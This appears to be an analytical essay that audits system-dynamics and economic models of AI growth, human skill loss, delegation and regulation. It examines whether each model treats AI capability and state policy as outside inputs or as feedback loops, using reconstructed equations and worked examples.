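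The model fits history almost too closely, with an average error of 2.83 percent for unemployment. American unemployment more than doubled after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2020 with the pandemic, and none of the eleven loops would produce either jump. If the comparison covers those years, the model probably has an outside input that the paper does not mention. A boundary chart would have shown whether it does.

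It would not have resolved every problem, because some of the reported results disagree. The Gini coefficient in scenario 3 is 0.42 in the final summary and 0.37 in an earlier table. According to the text, AI investment in scenario 2 grows by about 10 percent from 2025, which doesn't lead to $152 billion. Moosavihaghighi did this work alone and without funding, and he recommends that a larger team continue it. He also acknowledges a large exclusion by saying that, for simplicity, AI stands in for all the main sources of future technological progress.

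### AI fed in from outside

International Futures simulates 186 countries, covering population, energy, education, government and much else. Its developers at the University of Denver say it makes more variables endogenous, from a wider range of systems, than any other model. Scott and colleagues added AI to it in 2017 as an exogenous input.

Scott and colleagues score six technologies from 0 to 10, among them computer vision, robotics and machine reasoning. Vision starts at 3 in 2015 and reasoning at 1. Each score then rises at an annual rate that they estimated from test results, funding and research activity, and levels off near 10. General AI appears when reasoning reaches 5 and the others reach 10, which happens between 2040 and 2050. As reasoning continues to improve, a machine IQ index climbs from about 60 towards 200, and superintelligence follows near the end of the century.

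Users who disagree can multiply the growth rates by a number they choose, which nothing in the simulation can change. Reasoning has to grow by about 5.4 percent a year to get from 1 to 5 in 30 years, ignoring the levelling off. Doubling that rate would halve the time and bring general AI forward to about 2030, if the other technologies kept up.

Scott and colleagues expect feedback. They write that after general AI arrives, growing investment, know-how and popular interest will lead to superintelligence. But in the module they describe, the machine IQ index simply follows the reasoning score, and they leave AI's effects on productivity, jobs and trade to later work. So the module has no arrow from society to AI, and it doesn't yet have one in the other direction.

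An outside trend is especially hard to defend over such a long horizon, and it becomes outdated. The paper calls fully automated translation a distant dream and assumes language processing will not be nearly complete until around 2050. A user can correct the curve today by raising the multiplier, but the model will not show why the curve was wrong.

A fixed growth rate can also mislead anyone who runs the freezing test. If a score rises by 5 percent a year, the equation calculates each year's increase by multiplying the score by 0.05, so the score appears to drive its own growth. If the modeller freezes only the 5 percent, the score keeps growing, and she might call the growth self-reinforcing. Unless the equation represents a real process, such as AI systems helping to build better ones, she should freeze the score itself. The same caution applies to the 0.065 in Moosavihaghighi's model.

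The chart of gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has no numbers and a simpler structure. In it, capable AI becomes widely used, which displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Nothing in the description feeds back into capability, so if AI stopped improving, the chain would reach its last step and end. Any loss of influence in the chain must be driven from outside it.

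The chart has no feedback loop, which seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The paper classifies this risk as non-linear and names feedback loops as a typical source of non-linearity. Its historical parallel, the flash crash of May 2010, is interesting because it also involved a loop. One very large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, which drove the market down further. Almost $1 trillion in value vanished, and prices recovered within half an hour.

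The starting point also affects the remedies. The paper argues that because capable AI is largely desirable, most risk management has to happen further down the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. If the chart had an arrow from wide use back to capability, slowing adoption would also slow the growth of capability. The paper does present the chart as one possible scenario, without estimating probabilities.

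The model by Laddha and colleagues, at George Mason University, is harder to classify. It uses differential equations to link AI adoption with data centres, energy, water, carbon emissions and jobs. They vary the rate of AI adoption and the strength of policy pushback, then compare the peaks. Small increases in adoption significantly raise energy use, water use and emissions, and unemployment rises substantially despite retraining. Pushback shortens the period of emissions but raises emissions during it and makes unemployment worse.

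Both settings are exogenous. Adoption levels off during the simulated year, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the cause is unemployment and emissions or a fixed limit.

The part about jobs raises the same doubt. It takes its three groups from epidemic models, with workers at risk in place of the susceptible, the unemployed in place of the infected and the retrained in place of the recovered. In an epidemic, infected people infect others, which is a reinforcing loop. If the equations keep this loop, unemployment spreads from the unemployed to workers at risk. That could perhaps represent falling consumer spending, but the choice would need to be defended. If AI adoption moves people into unemployment instead, the loop is gone. The names of the three groups are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the model has the loop.

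### Diagrams that call themselves endogenous

Some studies include AI in the feedback loops but go no further than a causal diagram. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* (2026) examines why companies invest heavily in AI but often gain little from it. Its diagram, based on the literature and consultations with six experts, has four parts: investment, social inequality, security threats and the "augmented insider". In the diagram, early gains from AI lead to rising costs, distrust and new risks, which offset those gains.

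The abstract describes this as a model that emphasizes endogenous dynamics. In Martinez-Moyano and Macal's terms, that is structural endogeneity. Nobody can check for behavioural endogeneity without equations, and the study leaves quantification to future research. Until then, the model can suggest that inclusion, the study's main recommendation, would stabilize the system, but it can't show that the balancing loops are strong enough to do so.

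### The audit

The table applies the same questions to six works. "Unclear" means that the published description does not settle the point.

| Model | Capability or AI investment | State policy | Public opinion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavihaghighi | Investment endogenous; DeepSeek and firms' response to it exogenous | Endogenous in the loops, exogenous in the scenarios | Endogenous | Unclear without equations |
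| Scott and colleagues | Exogenous growth rates | Not linked to AI | Not linked to AI | AI progress externally driven; effects on people not computed |
| Laddha and colleagues | Adoption rate exogenous; other links to adoption unclear | Strength of pushback exogenous | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Exogenous starting point | Outside the chain, as a possible remedy | Excluded | Externally driven |
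| *Societal Change in the Age of AI* | Investment endogenous | Unclear | Distrust endogenous | Unclear without a simulation |
| AI Safety Camp team | Endogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Capability growth self-reinforcing unless regulation stops it; influence not computed |

The verdicts closely follow the first column. Where AI comes wholly from outside the model, as in International Futures and the pathway chart, the structure rules out a loop between society and AI. For the models with AI inside the loops, the published results omit the run that would show whether the loops or the outside inputs produce those results. None of the six models computes human influence, so none can confirm or refute the thesis of gradual disempowerment. They can at most support part of it, such as the claim that job losses feed further automation.

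The six works in the table are a small, non-random sample, so they do not show how common each choice is among modellers. They also differ in purpose, and two of the rows are based on abstracts. The field is growing, and the International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) list several more candidates, including work on AI agents in the policy feedback loop and on "delegation treadmills" in companies that adopt generative AI. Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle presented a study there of how nations' control of AI agents might evolve and influence national power. To place that study in the table, a reader would need to know whether national power also affects that control.

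## AI capability growth: constant, trend or result

The audit's verdict depended most on how AI capability was treated. A modeller can treat it in four ways, shown here in the notation of the two-variable model, where K is capability and D is delegation.

| Treatment | Simplest equation | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | dK/dt = 0 | AI changes little over the period, or the modeller only wants to compare better and worse AI |
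| Outside trend | dK/dt = f(t) | Nothing in the modelled society speeds AI up or slows it down |
| Result of revenue and investment | dK/dt = rD | Spending on AI follows its use, and spending buys capability |
| Result of AI doing AI research | dK/dt = sK^φ | Better AI makes better AI, and φ sets how strongly |

### A constant: skill and delegation chase each other

A constant suits a question such as what happens to people's skills when they work alongside AI of a given quality. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, study this with two equations. The first describes human skill, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

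dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn at rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, a share of 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, which is why H appears in the first bracket. The small constant ε (0.01) lets a complete beginner learn too. The factor 1 − H slows learning near mastery. The last term is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with D, the share of tasks people hand over.

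The second equation describes delegation. Park and colleagues write γ for the sensitivity of adoption; here it is g:

dD/dt = g(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more while AI is better than they are, and less while it is worse. The δ term adds social contagion. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

The equations form a reinforcing loop. Delegation reduces practice, so people lose skill, the gap between them and AI widens, and they delegate more. K has no equation of its own, so it stays fixed throughout each run.

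The loop can end in two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with no skill and complete delegation. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, 50 times at each of 50 values of K. When K was below 0.80, mean skill stayed above 0.80. Beyond that it fell steeply:

| AI capability, K | Mean skill at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

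They put the threshold near 0.85, where skill falls fastest as K rises. Changing the other parameters moves it between about 0.82 and 0.92.

In this model, a rise in AI capability (K) triggers the loss of skill, and the loop between delegation and skill sustains it. Suppose K rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and skill falls to 0.045. If K then returns to 0.80, AI is still far better than the people who use it, so they keep delegating and their skill stays low.

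Park and colleagues also call the trap practically irreversible. They estimate that with all AI removed, people with zero skill would need about 2,000 steps to get back to 0.5. That figure looks like a mistake. Learning starts at 0.0005 a step but speeds up as skill returns, and solving their first equation with D = 0 gives about 92 steps. Their sensitivity analysis also reports a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε. So people in this model stay trapped because they keep delegating, and if they stopped, they would recover within half the length of a simulation.

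The threshold depends on people's starting skill and delegation. In the simulations, skill starts at about 0.8 and delegation at about 0.1, so a K of 0.85 is only just above people's starting skill. The supplementary material describes other runs that start with skill at 0.95 and delegation at 0.02, in which skill stays close to 1 at every K below 1. A regulator who took 0.85 as a general danger level would be relying on the first set of starting values. The simulations also use a "scope" of 0.7, the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, but neither printed equation includes it, which makes the exact numbers hard to reproduce.

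Two experiments in the paper act on the loop from outside, using percentages that Park and colleagues set by hand. With K at 0.9, letting AI fail in a quarter of all steps raises final skill from 0.127 to 0.346, because people have to practise. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises it from 0.159 to 0.305. A society that noticed its skills fading might introduce such a rule itself, which would be a balancing loop the model lacks.

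### What the school tests can confirm

Park and colleagues have some evidence for the first equation. They took forgetting rates from four studies, including one in which experienced doctors' detection of precancerous growths fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy. Each study supplies only one observation, which a single adjustable rate can always match.

The main test uses 102 mathematics results from PISA, the international assessment of schoolchildren, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. A model with three parameters shared across countries accounts for about 95 percent of the variation. Separate straight lines for each country fit slightly better but need 30 parameters, and the simpler model scores better on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters.

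In this test, though, D is each country's rate of internet adoption, which Park and colleagues supply from outside the model. It ranges from 2 percent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 percent in Sweden. The delegation equation plays no part, so the fit doesn't test whether people delegate more once their skill has fallen. Like version A of the two-variable model, the test covers only one direction of the loop. Internet adoption is also a rough proxy for handing schoolwork to a machine, since pupils use the internet for much else. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states.

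To test the missing arrow from skill loss to delegation, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, while the quality of the AI stayed the same, and see whether those who lost skill later delegated more.

### The same trap from different equations

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) also treats AI skill as a constant. Learners in the model compare their own errors with the AI's and shift towards whichever does better. A learner's skill grows with practice and decays without it. The model again has two stable states, one with high skill and one with low skill.

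They also solve the model with delegation fixed. Everyone's skill then settles at a single stable level, wherever it started. A modeller who made delegation exogenous would therefore rule out the trap before running the model, even if she had every learning and forgetting rate right.

Huang and Vishnoi describe the danger line as a curve through all combinations of skill and delegation, and prove that better AI moves it so that more starting points lead to low skill. The curve includes a balance point where people are exactly as good as the AI. With their default rate of decay, this point occurs at a delegation of one third when AI skill is 0.5, and at about 5 percent when AI skill is 0.9. This supports the suspicion that Park and colleagues' threshold does not depend on AI capability alone.

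The losses can also stay hidden for a while. A learner may perform better with AI at first but later do worse than they would have without it, because they decide how much to delegate based on current results, while their skill depends on years of practice.

Holding K constant is hardest to defend over long periods. Park and colleagues estimate K from exam and coding scores relative to human experts. Their estimate rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 in March 2023 to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They list the fixed K as a limitation and expect that a growing K would speed up the slide into dependency.

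### What changes if delegation raises capability

People who delegate work to an AI can also change the AI. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) argues that working together changes AI capabilities, among other things. In the paper's simulated workflow, human review develops both the reviewers' expertise and the AI. On a larger scale, users provide AI developers with money and data.

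Park and colleagues' model needs one more equation to include this:

dK/dt = cD(1 − K)

Capability grows with delegation at a speed set by c and levels off at 1, where AI matches a fully skilled person. Neither this equation nor the derivation below comes from the paper.

Take a society with skill near 1, little delegation and no social contagion. The delegation equation then reduces to

dD/dt = −g(1 − K)D

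AI is still worse than people, so delegation shrinks. Meanwhile the delegation that remains pushes K up. Dividing this equation by the one for K cancels both D and 1 − K:

dD/dK = −g/c

Each rise of 0.01 in K therefore goes with a fall of 0.01 × g/c in delegation. K has to rise by 1 − K₀ to reach 1, where K₀ is its starting value, and delegation falls by (g/c)(1 − K₀) on the way. If there was more delegation than that to begin with, some is left when AI catches up with people. Nothing reduces it any longer, skills fade, and the loop takes over. Collapse follows roughly when initial delegation, D₀, satisfies

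D₀ > (g/c)(1 − K₀)

With K₀ = 0.9 and g = c, the danger line is at 0.1. If delegation starts at 0.05, it falls toward zero as K approaches 0.95, and people keep their skills.

This formula is a little optimistic, because people lose some skill during the race. Park and colleagues' baseline rates are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and g = 0.5. With these rates, c = 0.5 and skill starting at 1, stepping all three equations forward puts the line near 0.07. With K fixed at 0.9, the same calculation puts it near 0.25.

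Treating K as an outside trend leads to a third conclusion. If K rises to 1 whatever people do, some delegation always remains when K reaches 1, so any starting level of delegation above zero eventually leads to collapse.

| Treatment of K, starting at 0.9 | Initial delegation that ends in collapse | What drives the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Above about 0.25 | The loop between skill and delegation |
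| Trend that reaches 1 | Any, eventually | The trend triggers it, the loop sustains it |
| Result of delegation | Above about 0.07 | Loops inside the model, with no outside push |

People learn, forget and delegate in the same way in all three rows. In the last row, the danger line depends on delegation as well as capability, so a society can stay safe by delegating little while AI is weak. In the second row, caution only delays the danger. However, the value of c is invented, and whether real delegation raises capability this quickly depends mostly on money.

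### Growth that revenue and investment pay for

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how automation affects the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which produce "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Using more of it for training increases the share of tasks AI can do, and using more of it to run the trained systems increases the number of digital workers. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

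Several limits work against this reinforcing loop. Adding chips faster costs disproportionately more, and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the economy. Users can also include a resource, such as land, that no investment can increase.

GATE has a benevolent planner instead of companies. The planner sets investment to maximize a representative household's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets, and notes that the model therefore omits prices, wages and competition between AI companies.

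That is a reasonable simplification for a growth forecast, but it would spoil a study of disempowerment. The planner's objective always matches the household's, so the economy goes on serving people even when nobody works. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an economy might stop serving people once it no longer needs their labour. In GATE, displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good, and neither changes the planner's objective, so a user could automate every job in the model and never see people lose influence.

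The user sets government policy, with options to tax hardware, subsidize research or cap the size of training runs, and nothing in the simulation later tightens or repeals those measures. Epoch AI mentions rules reserving certain jobs, such as judge, for humans as a possible future addition. The three modules cover AI development, automation and the macroeconomy, and don't include public opinion.

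GATE keeps general productivity exogenous mainly for a mathematical reason. AI might speed up research in every field, and Epoch AI describes this as one of the effects that most interest economists. But for many settings, including it would make growth so explosive that future consumption has no limit, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve. Epoch AI says that leaving it out may make GATE's estimates too conservative. A modeller who leaves out a link for a similar reason should say so in the last column of her boundary record, because readers will otherwise assume that she thought the link was weak.

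*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) divides the variables in much the same way. Its equations determine capability, compute, data, energy and capital, while policy is an external control input.

The evidence for the investment loop is mixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect much of it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year and that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They consider it self-evident that better AI already lets individual companies afford more chips and data.

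The loop is barely visible so far in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investors finance most of AI companies' spending because of what they expect AI to earn. Version B of the two-variable model has an arrow straight from delegation to capability, but the effect seems to pass through investors' expectations, which should be a separate variable.

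Investors' expectations can break the link between delegation and capability growth. Capability can grow for years with little delegation if investors believe that AI will eventually do most work, and spending can fall while delegation is still rising if they lose confidence. The loop exists only to the extent that use and capability change investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers still need to estimate how capability affects companies' financing costs.

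### AI that does AI research

AI systems might also raise capability more directly, by improving the algorithms used to train their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even with human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs held fixed.

This is the run with frozen inputs, but with a stricter standard. The standard is stricter because knowledge of algorithms has almost no outflow, so a fixed team of researchers would keep adding to it even without feedback. A rising growth rate is much harder to explain without feedback.

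The exponent φ in the fourth equation of the first table shows the difference. Let K start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 100 percent a year:

- With φ = 0.5, growth slows. After ten years K has reached 36, and the rate is down to 17 percent.
- With φ = 1, the rate stays at 100 percent.
- With φ = 1.5, the rate keeps rising, and K becomes infinite after two years.

Progress leads to further progress in all three cases, but growth accelerates only in the last. Cunningham and colleagues call steady growth a knife-edge case because it requires φ to be exactly 1. The steady 21.1 percent growth in version B depended on a similar assumption, implicit in its linear equation.

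To estimate how strong the real loop is, they multiply three numbers, and the loop accelerates if the product exceeds 1:

1. *The return to research.* Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which gives 1.
2. *The response of research to capability.* This is how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
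3. *The response of capability to algorithms.* Existing data on training compute suggest about 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Direct evidence is scarce, so Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, said that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is just under 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration.

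That conclusion is uncertain because it depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress goes into the first number. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if research effort still tripled. The engineers' 9 percent would then exceed it. A slower estimate they list, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to 18 percent. The engineers' claim matters just as much. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the response would be about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold under any of these estimates.

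The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A modeller who treats the loop's strength as a constant should therefore try several values, including some above the threshold.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a system has two stages that each take a month, and AI makes one of them instant. Training then takes one month instead of two, but it can't get any faster until AI also speeds up the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of research than at others. Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful, in which case research alone would stall while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

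The research loop and the investment loop add up, so neither has to reach the threshold alone. With the engineers' figure, the research loop comes to about 0.56, and the investment loop would have to supply the other 0.44. Putting these numbers into Cunningham and colleagues' formula for both loops suggests that it would do so if one more index point raised AI companies' spending on training compute by about 7 percent. This is a rough extension of an already rough calculation, but it shows that a model with only one loop could miss an acceleration that the two produce together.

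A single K may not be enough either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at optimizing code while remaining mediocre at running a school. People would then have little reason to hand over more of their work, so a model that used one variable for both kinds of capability would overestimate how much they delegate.

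### Closing the loop without closing it through society

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the path from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and includes the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Its December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because the group now expected a smaller speed-up from this loop before full automation.

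The original version of this model combined a feedback loop with an outside trend. The AI Futures Project set the date of automated coding using data from METR, a research organization, on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The group has since changed its modelling. In a reply on its blog, it says that growth in computing power and human labour slows in the later years of the projection. Both inputs appear to be projections that do not depend on what AI earns or how people receive it. The group publishes its proposals on regulation separately from the forecast.

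Other models exclude society explicitly. In one by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), AI reaches a technological singularity by improving itself. As *Why do we need social singularity?* reports, they acknowledge that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions", apart from limits on resources. That paper's objection to assuming uninterrupted progress applies here too, and the objection is fair if somebody uses the model as a forecast. The model is a legitimate study of what self-improvement could do if nobody interfered, but it can't be used to estimate how likely interference is.

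A model used to study disempowerment can compute AI capability from its own variables and still treat it as external to society. If AI improves itself inside a few companies, capability grows through a reinforcing loop that affects wages, voters and schools but does not include them. Holding capability constant would then stop the loss of human influence once people had adjusted, just as it stopped delegation in version A.

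So the modeller should report separately what drives growth in capability and what drives the loss of human influence. In this example, growth in capability is self-reinforcing, but the loss of influence is driven from outside the social part of the model. Someone who reads only the first finding might think the model supports Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about feedback loops through the economy, culture and the state.

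### When society slows the growth

There are signs that society affects the growth of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Developers may build elsewhere, so the effect on total computing power could be much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues still think that political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration, and that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and further investment.

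Accidents could create another balancing link if they lead developers to pause training. A model with a constant K cannot represent this. In a model with a trend, the modeller has to shift the curve by hand. If capability is endogenous, the pauses can be part of a loop, and their effect depends on how often they happen.

Suppose capability grows by 20 percent in a year of uninterrupted training, and each serious accident stops training for two months. With one accident per year of training, developers train for 12 months out of 14, and growth falls to about 17 percent a year. With six accidents per year of training, they train half the time, and growth falls to 10 percent. If accidents become more frequent as people delegate more, growth keeps slowing but never ends, because training always resumes. Stops of a fixed length therefore create only a weak balancing loop. To end growth, the stops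 would have to get longer as accidents became more frequent, or lead to lasting limits.

Even these figures may overstate the effect. If a company keeps buying chips and improving algorithms while training is paused, its next system can recover some of the lost progress. But a pause that frightens investors could slow growth long after training resumes. The modeller has to decide which of these stocks keep growing during a pause, because she can't infer this from its length alone.

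### Where an outside trend is still good enough

An exogenous trend remains a sound choice for questions about the consequences of AI growth. A health ministry, for example, may want to know how many doctors will still be able to work without AI in 2035 if AI improves as fast as forecasters expect. It can answer that without knowing why AI improves, but it needs to try several trends, including one that levels off, because estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year.

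A trend also suits short forecasts. Delegation affects capability only after users' money reaches developers, who then have to build data centres and train new systems. In the two-variable model, a law that halved the delegation people sought barely changed capability in its first year. For a forecast of a year or two, uncertainty about the trend will usually matter more than leaving out the feedback from delegation to capability.

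The third case is a society too small to affect AI, like the country with 2 percent of AI companies' revenue. Treating capability growth as a trend can be right here, even over 20 years. But if many such countries use the same model to choose the same policy, their combined effect is no longer small, and each country's analysis will leave it out.

An exogenous K also has the practical advantage that the modeller can return it to its old value. A run that did this revealed the trap in Park and colleagues' model. When capability is endogenous, resetting it would cut the feedback loops that run through it, so she has to reset an exogenous input instead, for example by ending a temporary burst of public investment. It may be worth building both versions, the exogenous one to test whether lost skill or influence returns, and the endogenous one to test whether people's reliance on AI drives the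 whole process.

A trend is a poor choice when the question is whether disempowerment reinforces itself, because it rules out every feedback loop that passes through capability. It is also unsuitable for judging a policy that would cover most of the world's AI use, or for any horizon long enough for investors, voters and governments to react. In a worldwide model, that horizon is probably anything beyond about five years. A modeller who has to use a trend can at least test how much the results depend on it by letting delegation supply a tenth of the growth in K, then half, and reporting where the conclusion changes.

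## State policy: a lever, a response or a captured institution

Legal limits on AI could slow the growth of its capabilities, but a modeller has to decide what determines those limits. She can set them herself, make them tighten as harm grows, or make them depend on the industry they restrain.

| Treatment | What changes policy | Effect on the model's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | The user, on a chosen date | Adds no loop |
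| Response | Harm, and people's alarm about it | Adds a balancing loop |
| Captured institution | AI companies' money, or advice from AI | Adds a reinforcing loop |

### Policy as a lever

Treating state policy as a lever is useful for comparing policies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) starts from an economy without intervention and shows how several redistributive policies could each affect inequality. It covers three scenarios, in which AI is only a tool, automates some essential tasks, or automates all of them. Because every policy is compared with the same baseline, a reader can see what each one adds.

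The paper describes this process as ending in an economy where AI also makes all the essential decisions. A policy lever works just as well there as in the first scenario, because the set-up doesn't determine who would pull it. The exercise can show what a policy would do in a fully automated economy, but not whether any government would still be able and willing to adopt it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. A modeller could treat it as a policy lever by adding a switch that stops capability growth in 2030. This assumes that governments will have built the system by then and agreed to use it. If three governments had to agree, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of doing so, the chance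 of a pause would be only about one in three. Their willingness would probably also change as AI made them richer or frightened their voters, which a switch cannot represent.

### Policy as a response

If policy reacts to harm, a model that leaves out the reaction is missing a balancing loop. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a way to measure welfare under automation, holds its main parameters fixed, but acknowledges that rising inequality adds to political instability, which constrains further automation. Without that link, the model may overstate how far automation would go.

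The AI Safety Camp team whose inclusion rule favoured feedback put this kind of reaction at the centre of its model. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (June 2026), describe three layers:

- *Reality* contains the technology and markets that drive AI development.
- *Perception* contains present and expected harms.
- *Response* contains public concern, activism and industry influence, which together shape regulation at home and abroad.

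An arrow runs from regulation back to AI development. The team also identifies four core loops:

- Better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment, which produces better AI.
- Safety researchers use better AI to improve their control over it, but better AI is also harder to control.
- Growing capability causes harm now and raises the risk of losing control later. Both make the public angry, which leads to regulation that limits capability.
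- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, while vested interests obstruct it.

Activists and vested interests form a feedback loop only if something in the model also changes their strength. The team includes such a link for industry. As AI grows, the economy comes to depend on it, and this dependence funds lobbying against a pause, which allows AI to grow further.

Capability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means full artificial general intelligence. The team says many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. This limit is reasonable for a model about pausing AI. But a state would probably depend least on its citizens at about the same point, so the model is less useful for the later stages of disempowerment.

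The model also represents incidents as a smooth rate, although the events that anger the public are often sudden and make headlines. If politicians act only after a major scandal, one large scandal a year may produce a law when the same harm spread over twelve months would not.

*AI Safety Camp 11*, the programme's list of projects, explains some of these choices. The brief was to model possible routes to an international treaty pausing AI, without assuming that a treaty was the best intervention, and to provide insights for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The settings that users can easily change are therefore meant for activists and policymakers.

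WillPetillo and colleagues have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings systematically to show which conclusions hold when they change. They blame a lack of time and suitable tools. They also see the diagram as the main product and use the output mostly to check the diagram's consistency. When a run looked implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. That can expose errors, but it also makes a plausible run weak evidence for the model, because the team's expectations helped to select it.

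### How fast a limit has to grow

The same team built a much smaller model of a capacity that grows by itself and a limiter that tries to catch up. Its post describes the behaviour in words, and these equations are a reconstruction that reproduces it:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

C is AI capacity and L is the amount of capacity that regulation can restrain. The unrestrained part, C − L, drives the growth of both. It adds to capacity at rate a, and it prompts the state to add to the limits at rate b. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap, G = C − L:

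dG/dt = (a − b)G

The gap therefore closes if b is larger than a and widens if b is smaller. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.5 a year, C starts at 1 and L starts at 0.

| Response, b | C after 2 years | C after 5 years | C after 10 years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | Straight line |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 23.4 | Exponential |
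| 0 (L constant) | 2.7 | 12.2 | 148 | Exponential |

The last row shows the result when regulation is constant. Stricter rules would narrow the starting gap, but the gap would still grow exponentially as long as capacity starts above the limit. A modeller who holds policy constant has therefore ruled out levelling off before running the simulation.

WillPetillo and colleagues point out that the ratio of b to a determines the shape of the curve, while the other values affect only its scale. But the scale matters to the people living with the result. When b exceeds a, capacity levels off at

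C₀ + aG₀/(b − a)

where C₀ and G₀ are the starting values. That is 2 if b is 1, but 6 if b is 0.6 and 51 if b is 0.51. All three responses stop the growth, and the weakest may stop it long after the harm is done.

The team's main finding is that harm leads to regulation only through many steps, each of which weakens the response and adds delay. Suppose b would be 1.5 without losses and each of six steps passes on 80 percent. Only 26 percent gets through, so b falls to 0.39 and capacity grows exponentially. If one step instead doubles what it receives, perhaps because an incident alarms people more than the harm alone would justify, b is 0.98 and capacity levels off near 2. The team likewise considers it especially important to find steps that amplify the response.

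A delayed response can be as damaging as a weak one. If regulation responds to the gap as it was one year earlier, with b at 1 and no response during the first year, capacity climbs to about 2.6 before falling back towards 2. If capacity can't fall, it stays at least that high. With a delay of more than 1.2 years, the swings in capacity grow over time. Weakening the response can prevent this, but once the delay exceeds 1/a, which is two years here, no value of b makes capacity settle.

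This is a good argument for the team's interest in transparency laws. One of the team's examples is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill. However mild it looks, such a law can make every later rule more effective if it lets a government learn about incidents sooner.

### Policy as a captured institution

In the small model, regulation never weakens. Suppose that lobbying, loopholes and new techniques remove a fraction m of it each year:

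dL/dt = b(C − L) − mL

Capacity stops growing only if L equals C. But then there is no gap, so the state stops adding rules, the existing ones weaken and the gap opens again. With b at 1 and m at 0.05, capacity no longer levels off but grows in the long run by 4.2 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years. With m at 0.2, it doubles in under six years. Tripling b with m at 0.05 slows growth to about 1 percent a year but doesn't stop it.

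This assumes that the state stops tightening its rules once they have caught up. Still, it suggests that a modeller should not treat a law as permanent just because a parliament has passed it.

Capture can enter the model in several places. Lobbyists can delay new rules (a smaller b), weaken existing ones (a larger m) or win subsidies for AI (a larger a). Capture forms a reinforcing loop only if AI growth increases the lobbyists' influence. If the industry spends the same amount on politics whatever its size, its lobbying is an outside input.

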